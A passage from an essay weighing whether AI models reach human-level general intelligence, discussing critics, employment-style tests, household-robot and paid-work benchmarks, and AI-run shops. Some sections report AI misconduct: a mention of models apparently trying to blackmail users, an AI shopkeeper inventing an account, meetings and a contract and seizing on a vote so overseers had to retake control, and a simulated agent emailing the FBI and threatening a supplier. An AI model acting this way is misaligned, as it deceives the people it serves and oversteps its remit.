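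Conner complains that this doesn't address the view he has in mind, on which a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. He is right that the two added remarks do little against that view. The oracle itself may do more, because a single conceivable case can refute a claim about what intelligence has to include, just as Block's table of stored answers could refute a definition. (The concession about goals may also become out of date. Another reader asked about experiments in which models had apparently tried to blackmail their users. If models turn out to have goals of their own, Chen and colleagues won't need the oracle, but that wouldn't make them wrong about it.)

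### A human yardstick

Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, noticed a clash between the definition and the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. Yet they accuse critics of "anthropocentric bias", or wrongly treating humans as the standard, for saying that some human cognitive tasks involve moving around in the world. Story thinks the alien on the radio might well be intelligent but would lack general intelligence as they define it, because it couldn't do things like control a body.

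Chen and colleagues can answer that a human standard sets the amount of ability required without setting its form, just as engineers can rate an engine in horsepower without requiring it to resemble a horse. This seems to remove the contradiction, but horsepower is a useful measure because physicists had a clear idea of power that didn't depend on horses. There is no such agreed idea of intelligence, so Chen and colleagues have to decide for themselves which human abilities are essential to intelligence and which only reflect the form it takes in humans.

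They argue that intelligence does not require movement, autonomy or fast learning. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. On Chollet's measure, though, the faster learner is more intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had made a related complaint about a 2023 claim by two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, which implied that these abilities were less important, but they didn't explain why. To avoid the same mistake, Chen and colleagues need a reason for calling an ability inessential that doesn't depend on whether models have it. They use a real person, Hawking, to argue that movement is inessential, but only an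 imaginary oracle to argue the same about autonomy.

*Turing cycles*, a short reply to the essay, rejects the search for a single measure. On this view, human-level intelligence is a set of related abilities, so the answer to the question is yes in one sense and no in another. That may be the most accurate answer, but it would not help someone decide whether to trust a model to run a ministry, because she would still need to know which of those abilities the job requires.

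### Whether people and models are both black boxes

In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to the second step of the argument. Chen and colleagues treat a person and a model as two black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the person is a black box. Nobody fully knows how a human mind produces its answers, and people got the concept of intelligence from human minds, so no rival explanation of human behaviour is available or needed. A model does have a rival explanation, because engineers built it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and he thinks this mechanism accounts for its output without assuming that the model understands anything. To establish AGI, he argues, one would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

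The philosopher Edward Feser reaches a similar conclusion in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that computers process symbols without any sensitivity to what the symbols mean, so they can only simulate intelligence. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask, as the fourth step does, which explanation fits the evidence best. He compares this to stage magic, where nobody treats real magic as a possible explanation of Penn and Teller's tricks because everyone knows they use sleight of hand.

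Chen and colleagues have a good answer to both. If neuroscientists one day traced every nerve impulse that led the minister from waiting lists to housing, they would have explained how she reasoned so well, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't reasoned. Vannacci says he doesn't consider AGI impossible in principle, but every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so his condition would exclude any machine that engineers fully understood. Engineers are also a long way from understanding this one. "It predicts the next token" describes what they trained a model to do but doesn't explain why it succeeds, just as "she tries to give checkmate" doesn't explain why a grandmaster wins. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

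The comparison with conjurors fails at a different point. Penn and Teller only appear to saw a woman in half, but a machine that appears to prove a theorem may well have produced a valid proof. Feser would say that the machine doesn't understand the proof. He may be right, but then the machine lacks a grasp of meaning, which a position in society would not obviously give it.

Vannacci is still right that the two cases differ, because people know much more about other people than about machines. Maudlin's point about imitation apples applies here too. The second step of the argument confuses two kinds of equal treatment. Machines and people should have to show the same abilities, but the same performance can support different conclusions about them. Chen and colleagues reply that there is already far more evidence for models than anyone demands of a person. That is true, and it would be enough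 if the extra evidence covered the abilities in doubt, but more olympiad medals would be poor evidence of practical reasoning.

### Task performance and persistent goals

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus deny that good performance on tasks is sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They point out that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They also cite medical studies in which models became unreliable after small changes to the questions and stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests the models weren't using that information.

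They also draw on psychology to argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. This didn't show that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty.

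Of these, the study of news sources most weakens the comparison with an oracle, because it is dangerous to rely on an adviser who sounds equally sure of everything. Researchers found this fault by testing models, and developers can work on it. The economic evidence is less persuasive. Marcus and his co-authors cite analyses from 2023 of how many workplace tasks AI could do, which are too old to settle anything about the models of 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that depends on how firms use the machines as well as on how intelligent the machines are.

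The best reply to the criticism of tests is to ask which results would be enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks, on the grounds that the available ones don't assess everything general intelligence requires. A critic who says this can describe what a better set would include, as Marcus has done as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. He can consistently say that the models of February 2026 fell well short of full marks. But then he and Chen disagree about which tests a machine has to pass, and both accept that tests could settle the question.

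Marcus and his co-authors raise another objection that more tests might not answer. They say that AGI originally meant, among other things, pursuing goals autonomously, and that current models lack persistent goals, struggle to reason over long stretches, and need people to formulate their tasks and correct their work. These weaknesses are separate. A system that loses track of what it is doing halfway through a long job is less competent as a result, and Chen and colleagues should count that against it.

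Having no persistent goals of one's own is different. A woman who spends five years compiling a dictionary because a publisher pays her to is very persistent, though the goal is the publisher's, and a machine might be just as persistent with a goal its owner assigned. The role argument emphasises the weakness of needing other people to formulate the task. The oracle example doesn't remove that weakness, because the people who consult an oracle formulate its task.

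### Finding out what is worth doing

A commenter at Leiter Reports turned this last point into an argument that the oracle could not be generally intelligent. In the commenter's view, people call a response intelligent only in relation to a goal it serves, and if the goal belongs to the user, as it does with a calculator, then so does the intelligence. A generally intelligent system also has to cope with new and open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task. It must therefore work out for itself what is worth doing, which requires goals of its own. As for the oracle at Delphi, the commenter says that the Greeks credited it with divine purposes and that it chose to wait for questions.

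The point about ownership is weak. A girl who plays chess only because her father insists may still play brilliantly, and nobody would credit her father with her moves. The point about generality is much better because it restates premise 2 of the role argument. If someone always has to tell a system which problem to work on, the system does only part of what the minister did.

Another participant replied that language models already do some of this. Models that reason step by step appear to set subgoals, keep track of them, and return to an earlier one after reaching a dead end. According to this reply, companies keep their models from forming larger goals because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk, and researchers have been investigating "autotelic" agents, which develop their own goals. The lack of larger goals would then be more a product decision than a limit of the technology.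 If so, it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a change in company policy would hardly make a model generally intelligent, just as the arrival of a ship would hardly make the castaway generally intelligent.

Subgoals may also account for more of the minister's case than the commenter allows. If she had always wanted old people to be healthier, then housing was a new subgoal, and a system could make the same discovery while pursuing a goal someone else had given it. But finding subgoals would not let it decide whether that goal was worth pursuing.

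Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want to leave room for judging which ends are worth having, but their claim is more cautious than the commenter's. AI researchers usually separate intelligence from the choice of ends. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that sets out to fill the world with paperclips, which is superb at finding means to a worthless end. The commenter might accept that this machine is intelligent, since it has a goal of its own. But it never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making, so if general competence includes finding out what is worth doing, the machine doesn't have general intelligence, even if it outwits everyone who tries to stop it. That conclusion is hard to believe, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't have to accept it. They can say that the machine has one kind of intelligence and lacks another that people have good reason to value.

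Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that what counts as intelligence depends partly on which machines people want. A machine that could judge ends might form its own view of the goals it received and sometimes resist them, while a machine without that ability would serve any goal. They think the public should have a say in this choice, not only engineers. They draw on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who saw democracy as a kind of social intelligence, in which people argue, vote, see what happens and revise their aims. This describes the minister better than the idea that she worked out her ends alone, since a hostile parliament told her what was wrong with them. It also means that the ability to judge ends belongs partly to parliaments, so an individual machine, much like an individual person, would not have all of it alone.

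### What the oracle lacks

Suppose the minister has Chen's oracle, which answers every question well. She asks how many more surgeons she needs to shorten the waiting lists. The oracle could name a number, but a good answer would be that more surgeons won't help much, because the wards are full of old people who have nowhere to live. To say this, it would have to pick out the facts about housing from everything else in the ministry's files, although her question gave no hint of them. That ability seemed to separate the minister from a system with full marks in politics, but the oracle would need it too in order to answer every question well.

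She could also ask the oracle each morning what to work on that day, or which of her aims to give up. If those answers are good too, the oracle can judge what is worth doing, though it still pursues nothing beyond the question it is given. If she went away for two weeks, it would do nothing while the hospitals filled up. This would be a terrible fault in a minister, but it is a lack of agency, and it is hard to name any intelligence the oracle is missing. Similarly, if a physicist never began anything on her own after a stroke but could still solve any problem a colleague brought her, people would say she had lost her drive.

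If such an oracle is conceivable, intelligence doesn't require lasting goals of one's own, and the constitutive claim loses one of its more plausible versions. The evidential claim is unaffected, because Chen and colleagues stipulate that the oracle's answers are accurate, and no real system comes with that guarantee. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it. When a machine recommends flats instead of surgeons, the minister can examine the reasons given, but she can only find out whether the recommendation was right by building the flats and counting the patients a few years later.

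## Employment, elder care and freelance projects as tests

Even if a job applicant answers every question well, the employer finds out whether she can do the work only by letting her do it. This is why many jobs begin with a probation period. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested a similar approach for machines. His article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test".

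To pass Nilsson's employment test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. Nilsson proposed it in place of Turing's game because he reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including paid jobs. The interrogator in Turing's game can't demand practical demonstrations, but under Nilsson's test a machine that claims to be able to run a hospital would have to run one. The employment test can also show progress one job at a time, whereas a loss in Turing's game reveals little about how far a machine has to go.

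The fraction of jobs a mind can do is a strange measure of its intelligence. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 831 American occupations. A surgeon who can do only her own job scores 1 ÷ 831, or about 0.12 per cent. A machine that can do nine clerical jobs scores about 1.08 per cent, but nobody would call it nine times as intelligent as the surgeon. The score leaves out the many other jobs she could have trained for.

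Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and against building a special system for each. But his scoring rule doesn't require this generality, because a thousand specialised programs could also cover all the jobs. They could even run on one computer. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quotes Turing's remark that a single universal machine can do the work of many different ones. A computer that ran a thousand unrelated programs would get full marks on the employment test but might still be unable to learn a new job.

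### Twenty years in one house

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed just two jobs as a replacement for Turing's test, on which he thought some stupid chatbots had done well. In the first, a robot lives with an ageing man, whom Brooks calls Rodney, and helps him stay in his own home for ten or twenty years.

The robot has to know who is family, who is a friend and who is only delivering a parcel. When Rodney's daughter arrives, it may need to whisper that he is cranky today, perhaps because a medicine disagrees with him. Brooks thinks it needs a model of who knows what, who ought to know it, and whose information is wrong or out of date. Rodney's grandchild grows from a baby into a college graduate, who won't want the robot to talk to her as it did when she was two. As Rodney gets frailer, the robot takes over more of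 the housework and then has to help him in the bathroom. At some point it may have to take its main instructions from someone else.

One morning the robot helps Rodney out of bed and notices that his pyjamas are wet. Rodney sees that it has noticed and says, "please don't tell my children/doctor". Brooks expects early robots to follow a fixed rule about whether to keep such a secret. He would expect a robot with human intelligence to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and to explain how it did so.

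An examiner could test a good deal of this without waiting twenty years:

| What the robot has to do | How to test it separately | What comes only from the years together |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a used tissue from a sock on the floor | Show it photographs of floors | Almost nothing |
| Track who knows what | Tell it a story in which three relatives each hear part of the news | What it told each of them itself, and how they took it |
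| Treat the grandchild according to her age | Ask it to explain something to a toddler and then to a student | Noticing that this particular girl has outgrown the old manner |
| Understand Rodney's failing speech | Play it recordings of other old people | What Rodney means when he says "the red thing over there" |
| Decide whether to keep his secret | Give it a written case and mark its reasons | What he has asked before, and what happened when somebody told |

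Most of what the robot can learn only through years with the family is knowledge of that one household. Suppose the family replaces it in its twelfth year with an excellent human nurse. She doesn't know which red thing Rodney means, or that his daughter began looking at nursing homes the last time she heard about an accident. Nobody would think the nurse less intelligent for that, but the family would expect her to learn such things within a few months, faster than a dull nurse would. Short tests therefore don't miss a part of intelligence by leaving out this shared history, though building it does take intelligence, because the nurse has to notice what matters on days when nobody has told her to pay attention.

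### A week with Margaret and Arthur

Researchers have already turned many of Brooks's items into separate tests. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated household robot. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks, one of them in the home of an older married couple, Margaret and Arthur. Margaret mentions on Tuesday what she likes to drink, and the robot should remember it on Thursday. In another household, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. When Aria asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies.

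GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of the episodes, the best result of any model. Kim and colleagues also took the best model from each of six developers and found that, on average, these passed 87.4 per cent of the memory episodes but only 66.1 per cent of those about other people's knowledge and beliefs. In one of the latter, somebody throws away a rotten apple while a housemate is out, and the housemate comes home and asks for it. A short test was therefore enough to show that Brooks was right to treat "who knows what" as a separate difficulty.

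However, the history in these episodes isn't a record of what the robot actually did. Before each episode, Kim and colleagues give every model a record of the week so far in which the robot has always answered correctly. If the robot tells Aria about the slideshow on Tuesday, the record it gets on Wednesday still shows that it kept the secret, so its errors never build up. This is a sensible way to make the episodes independent, but Kim and colleagues list it as one of the benchmark's limits. In their standard set-up, a separate model also reads the record and picks out preferences, schedules and promises worth storing. Astra can look these up, so it doesn't have to recognise a casual remark as a promise, which was the hard part for the forgetful shopkeeper with the coat.

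Kim and colleagues also designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. The slideshow meets this requirement, since almost anyone would agree that the robot should protect a harmless surprise without lying. The wet pyjamas episode doesn't, because people who love Rodney equally could disagree about it for years. A daughter might want to know immediately, while a doctor might think a single accident can wait. Some of that disagreement is about how much privacy matters, which an intelligence test can leave out. But predicting what Rodney will hide next time if the robot tells on him now does take intelligence. An examiner could still mark the robot's reasons without requiring a particular verdict, as law examiners do.

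### The first dialysis ward

Brooks's second job needs no body and takes much less time. A hospital gives a planning system a fixed space and asks it to design a dialysis ward. The system has to choose the equipment, staff, opening hours and layout. It also has to plan for things the request doesn't mention, such as boredom in the waiting room, or terrible traffic that makes several patients late for treatment that keeps them alive. When the hospital tries to save money, the system should defend the parts that matter, and it should be able to explain its choices to an insurer. Brooks adds that it has to do all this as if nobody had ever designed a dialysis ward, so it can't rely on thousands of earlier examples.

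This job counts against a simple version of the role argument. The planner has to find most of the problems itself, even though the job is a commission with a client and an end date rather than a lasting position. The minister took two years to discover that housing was causing her waiting lists. A planner could show a similar ability in a few weeks by asking how patients without cars will reach the ward.

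This test would be hard to run. Language models have read about dialysis wards, so an examiner would have to ask for a kind of place that doesn't exist yet, and then nobody would have much experience of what a good one looks like. Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Brooks's essay, is that people usually do new things badly at first and improve them afterwards, so a system that got a ward right on the first attempt would be better than human. A fair test of human-level ability would let the planner open a mediocre ward, watch it for a year and design a second one.

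Brooks offers no score for either job. He says people would know that the systems were doing well only by "continuously challenging them and evaluating them over many years", and compares this to a PhD, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice test. This is surely how people judge colleagues, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose a planner within days.

### Tests made from paid work

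Two groups published tests in October 2025 that do give a score. Both built them from work that people had done for money.

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of American GDP and chose 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

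Other experts from the same occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks. They compared the products without being told which came from a person, and each comparison took them over an hour. The blinding was imperfect, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the first models tested, as good as the expert's or better 47.6 per cent of the time. Two human graders agreed with each other in only 71 per cent of cases.

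Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI systems on 240 projects, including architecture, video, product design and computer games. Most of the freelancers they recruited sold them finished jobs with the original instructions and files, and they added some work from elsewhere online. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. Three evaluators compared each system's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, though agreement is easier when most of the work is plainly unacceptable. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The best system, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent).

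By 2026 this figure was much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of about one project. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave them better supporting software than earlier models had. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

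In the same month of 2025, the best AI systems matched experts on nearly half of one set of paid digital work and on one fortieth of another. The two studies used somewhat different standards, but the gap is probably mainly due to the choice of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started from a government database of what people in each occupation do. According to Mazeika and colleagues, this produced tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Their own study used freelance projects, which included many kinds of work, such as building designs and computer games, that the models of 2025 usually did badly and had trouble checking. Both choices were reasonable, but anyone using the two studies to estimate how much of people's paid work a machine could do would have got answers that differed by a factor of nineteen.

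### Cutting a job into pieces

These two tests are the best material so far for judging the decomposition reply, which holds that testing a machine on a role's tasks also tests whether it can fill the role. Its supporters can point out that if someone followed a hospital manager for a year and wrote down everything she did, the list would be long but finite. They can then ask what she has that a machine lacks if the machine can do each item on the list when asked.

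Nobody assigns her these tasks. She chose each item on the list herself, and decided when to do it and which papers to use. In GDPval, a professional has made those decisions before the model starts. The request gives the full context and comes with the relevant reference files, as many as 38 of them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that outside the test, people often have to work out for themselves which task to do and what it involves. When they gave a model less context, it did worse.

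A job also includes work that falls between its separate tasks. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to decide when to pass a problem on, whom to ask and what help to request. These decisions don't produce a document. If she makes them badly, ten colleagues lose an afternoon, even though her written answers to customers may still be excellent.

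How much is lost by splitting a job into tasks depends on the job. Freelancing loses the least, because clients have already defined the task. A company that wants a logo has decided that it needs one, written a brief and set a price, and it buys little besides the logo. The decomposition reply is close to the truth for that sort of work, and the Remote Labor Index is a good test of such work. Care work loses the most, because on a good day with Rodney nothing notable happens and the care worker has no file to send to a grader.

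When researchers divide work into tasks for a test, who chooses the tasks matters as much as how the work is divided. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They removed categories that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose success can't be judged immediately, such as raising a website's position in search results. They also left out work that involves talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. The final set covers 23 categories. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that involves communication between people or much unwritten know-how.

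Together, these exclusions remove nearly everything that distinguishes a role from a set of tasks. Each is sensible, since a test needs work that a stranger can grade at a desk, and the Remote Labor Index evaluators took about 11 minutes per project. A minister's housing policy, by contrast, needs years before anyone can evaluate it, and she carries it out entirely through other people. A larger sample would still leave out such work, because the selection rule excludes it.

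Brand and Burnham (2026) review these two tests and a third in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect systems with better scores to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a digital profession from end to end. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* attributes the difference between tasks and jobs to "messiness", meaning situations where the instructions are ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps.

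A supporter of decomposition can answer that these are the faults of first versions, and that somebody can write another test for anything a critic names as missing. Patwardhan and colleagues plan tasks with more interaction. Kim and colleagues already test whether a robot asks the right question when an instruction is ambiguous, and whether it steps in without being asked.

That answer is mostly right, and it is a good reason to expect the gap to shrink. But the added tests look less and less like pieces of a job. To find out whether a system notices what nobody has mentioned, testers have to leave it in a busy situation for some time and see what it does. If the situation lasts long enough and real people in it depend on the system, the testers have given it the job. Supporters who repair the decomposition reply in this way therefore end up making the extension reply.

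### Asking for breakfast

Some of the same difficulty appears in a fifteen-minute errand. Foresight Institute describes the Wozniak test, in which a machine must make coffee in a randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's employment test. The kitchen is unfamiliar, but the goal is clear, which would be less true if the machine had to make breakfast.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an October 2026 study, compares two ways of setting a kitchen task. A standard robot benchmark has a task called "cook bacon", in which the robot succeeds once every slice has been heated past a certain temperature. The robot can therefore succeed even if it burns the bacon and leaves the stove on.

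"Could you make me breakfast?" states a need, and no single condition captures it. A slice of toast would do, and so would eggs and coffee, though they would serve the person differently well. The researchers sketch a way to grade the request anyway. In their illustration, toast is worth 0.5, egg on toast 0.8, and both with coffee 1. The resident has to leave in 15 minutes. Breakfast keeps its full value until then and loses it steadily over the next 15 minutes. If the two numbers are multiplied, toast after ten minutes earns

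0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

while the full breakfast after 25 minutes earns

1 × (30 − 25) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33.

The robot that makes only toast does better. The grader also considers unstated duties, such as closing the refrigerator within a minute of opening it and turning off an empty burner within two minutes.

Astra did extremely well on several standard robot benchmarks when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. In a simulated flat where people stated only their needs, it had no demonstrations, and time kept passing while it thought, it made mistakes that a ten-year-old might avoid. It opened the refrigerator to put the milk away, went off to carry fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg that had set, but acted so late that the egg had burned to charcoal. The researchers describe a handful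 of such episodes and give no success rate, so we can't conclude much about how often Astra fails. Slow thinking and clumsy arms explain some of these failures better than poor judgement does. The refrigerator failure is more interesting because Astra had opened the door itself and seems to have stopped considering it.

A test can state a task as a need, which brings it much closer to a job. But somebody still had to decide that egg on toast was worth 0.8. The researchers recommend checking such values against how people rank the outcomes, which would work for breakfast in general but less well for Rodney's breakfast in the fifteenth year. He asks for bacon, which his doctor has forbidden, and he is 91 and enjoys few other things. A clever carer can learn what he likes, since that is a fact about him. But how to balance it against the doctor's advice is the same kind of question as whether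 to keep his secret, and a table of values would only give its author's opinion.

### One job or every job

Suppose a robot did look after Rodney well for fifteen years. Would that show general intelligence, or only skill at looking after Rodney?

A machine can clearly pass Nilsson's test for some jobs without having human-level intelligence. Before electronic calculators, people worked as calculators, doing sums for a living. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the machine took over this job but could do nothing else. When the people it replaced retrained, it couldn't do their new jobs.

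Elder care looks different for a reason Dennett gave when he defended Turing's game. An interrogator who can ask anything forces the builders to prepare the machine for nearly everything. The builders of a machine that will work in a household for fifteen years must do the same, because nobody can list in advance the visitors, illnesses, quarrels and broken boilers it will have to deal with. The builders of a calculator, by contrast, knew every kind of question it would face. So success in a job is evidence of general intelligence to the extent that nobody could have prepared the machine for what the job involved. Brooks believes that most human occupations are as demanding in this respect as his two. He probably overestimates some of them, such as the work once done by human calculators.

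Even a very open job leaves many abilities untested. Caring for Rodney never requires proving a theorem, and a robot with the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange might look after him very well but be very bad at planning a ward. Nilsson's fraction addresses this by counting many jobs, but the jobs people do change over time. If machines can do forty out of a hundred jobs, the score is 40 per cent. If employers then give those forty jobs to machines, and people move into ten new jobs that machines can't do, there are seventy jobs "ordinarily performed by humans" and machines can do none of them. The score has fallen to zero, although no machine has got worse.

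Fixing the list of jobs at a certain date would exclude new jobs, which are the ones we most want to know about. Mazeika and colleagues think that a system able to do all current remote work, without merely fitting the examples, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs. That seems plausible, but a system that scores 15.8 per cent can't yet test the claim. A more direct method would be to apply Chollet's idea to employment and measure how long a system takes to become good at a job its builders had never heard of. Nilsson's wish for machines that people could teach fits this approach, as does an ordinary probation period, in which the employer watches how fast a new person learns. Similarly, the family could lend their robot to a neighbour who runs a shop to see whether it was generally intelligent or only good with Rodney.

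## Running a shop for months

AI systems have been running shops since early 2025. These shops are the most direct evidence so far on whether a machine can pursue one goal for months among people. Most involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps.

One of the first such shops was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic told Claude, which it nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit by selling popular products and to keep its balance above zero. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes, and chat on Slack with its customers, nearly all Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and also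 acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

### A month at a loss

Claudius lost money. Its funds fell most sharply when it bought a lot of metal cubes, an office joke that began with a request for a tungsten cube, and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 for six online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

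Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, and one of them pointed out that they were 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If an interviewer had asked about the policy, Claudius would have given a sensible answer, which is why supporters of the role argument want to see what a system does as well as what it says. Anthropic thinks the cause was partly Claude's training to be helpful, and that better instructions and tools could fix much of the problem.

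On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie and deliver products in person. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It later recorded a meeting with security that never happened, in which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It then went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. A five-minute conversation with Claudius on 30 March would probably have given no hint that this would happen.

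### New models and a boss

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the job to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. A second *Project Vend* report (Anthropic, 2025) says that loss-making weeks became rare while the business spread to New York and London. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for an item.

Claudius also had a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash may have been a hindrance, since it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. A routine rule that Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a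 request helped more.

People had noticed what was going wrong and written that rule. The models had also improved, but Anthropic changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of the profit came from each.

People also stepped in while the shop was running. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were keen until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. When staff voted on a name for Cash, Claudius misunderstood the vote and declared that an employee, Mihir, was now chief executive, so the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius also could not pay for stock itself, so a person checked every purchase.

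Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the agent in their office. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to trick the agent, which most customers wouldn't do, but a shopkeeper has to cope with the few who would.

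### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also built a simulation, which lets many models run the same business. The first version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave each model $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model had to email suppliers, restock the machine and set prices, while a formula calculated how much customers bought based on the price, season and weather. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

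| Player | Runs | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | $373 | $264 |

The human baseline is one person who played for five hours without preparation, so it is weak evidence of what people can do. That person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, whereas every model had runs that failed. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose average was far above the human's score, had a run in which it sold nothing.

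The collapses usually began with a small mistake, when the model tried to stock the machine on the morning of a scheduled delivery, before the goods had arrived. It only had to check again later. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet once announced that the business had closed, and when its account was still charged the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover in one run. After more than 800 unproductive messages, it reread an old email, noticed that the email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, and started selling.

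Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their working memory had filled up, and this was not the main cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

The second version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and has harsher conditions. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Models are scored only on their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. The leading models keep working steadily to the end of the simulated year, which the models of early 2025 couldn't do.

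Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The estimate would be more convincing if somebody had played the year and made that much.

### Two hundred steps in a row

Long jobs are hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a job has 200 steps and any single error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes with probability

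0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

At 99.9 per cent per step, the probability is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82.

An examiner who tested each step separately could easily miss this difference, because the first agent would get full marks on a test of 100 steps more than a third of the time.

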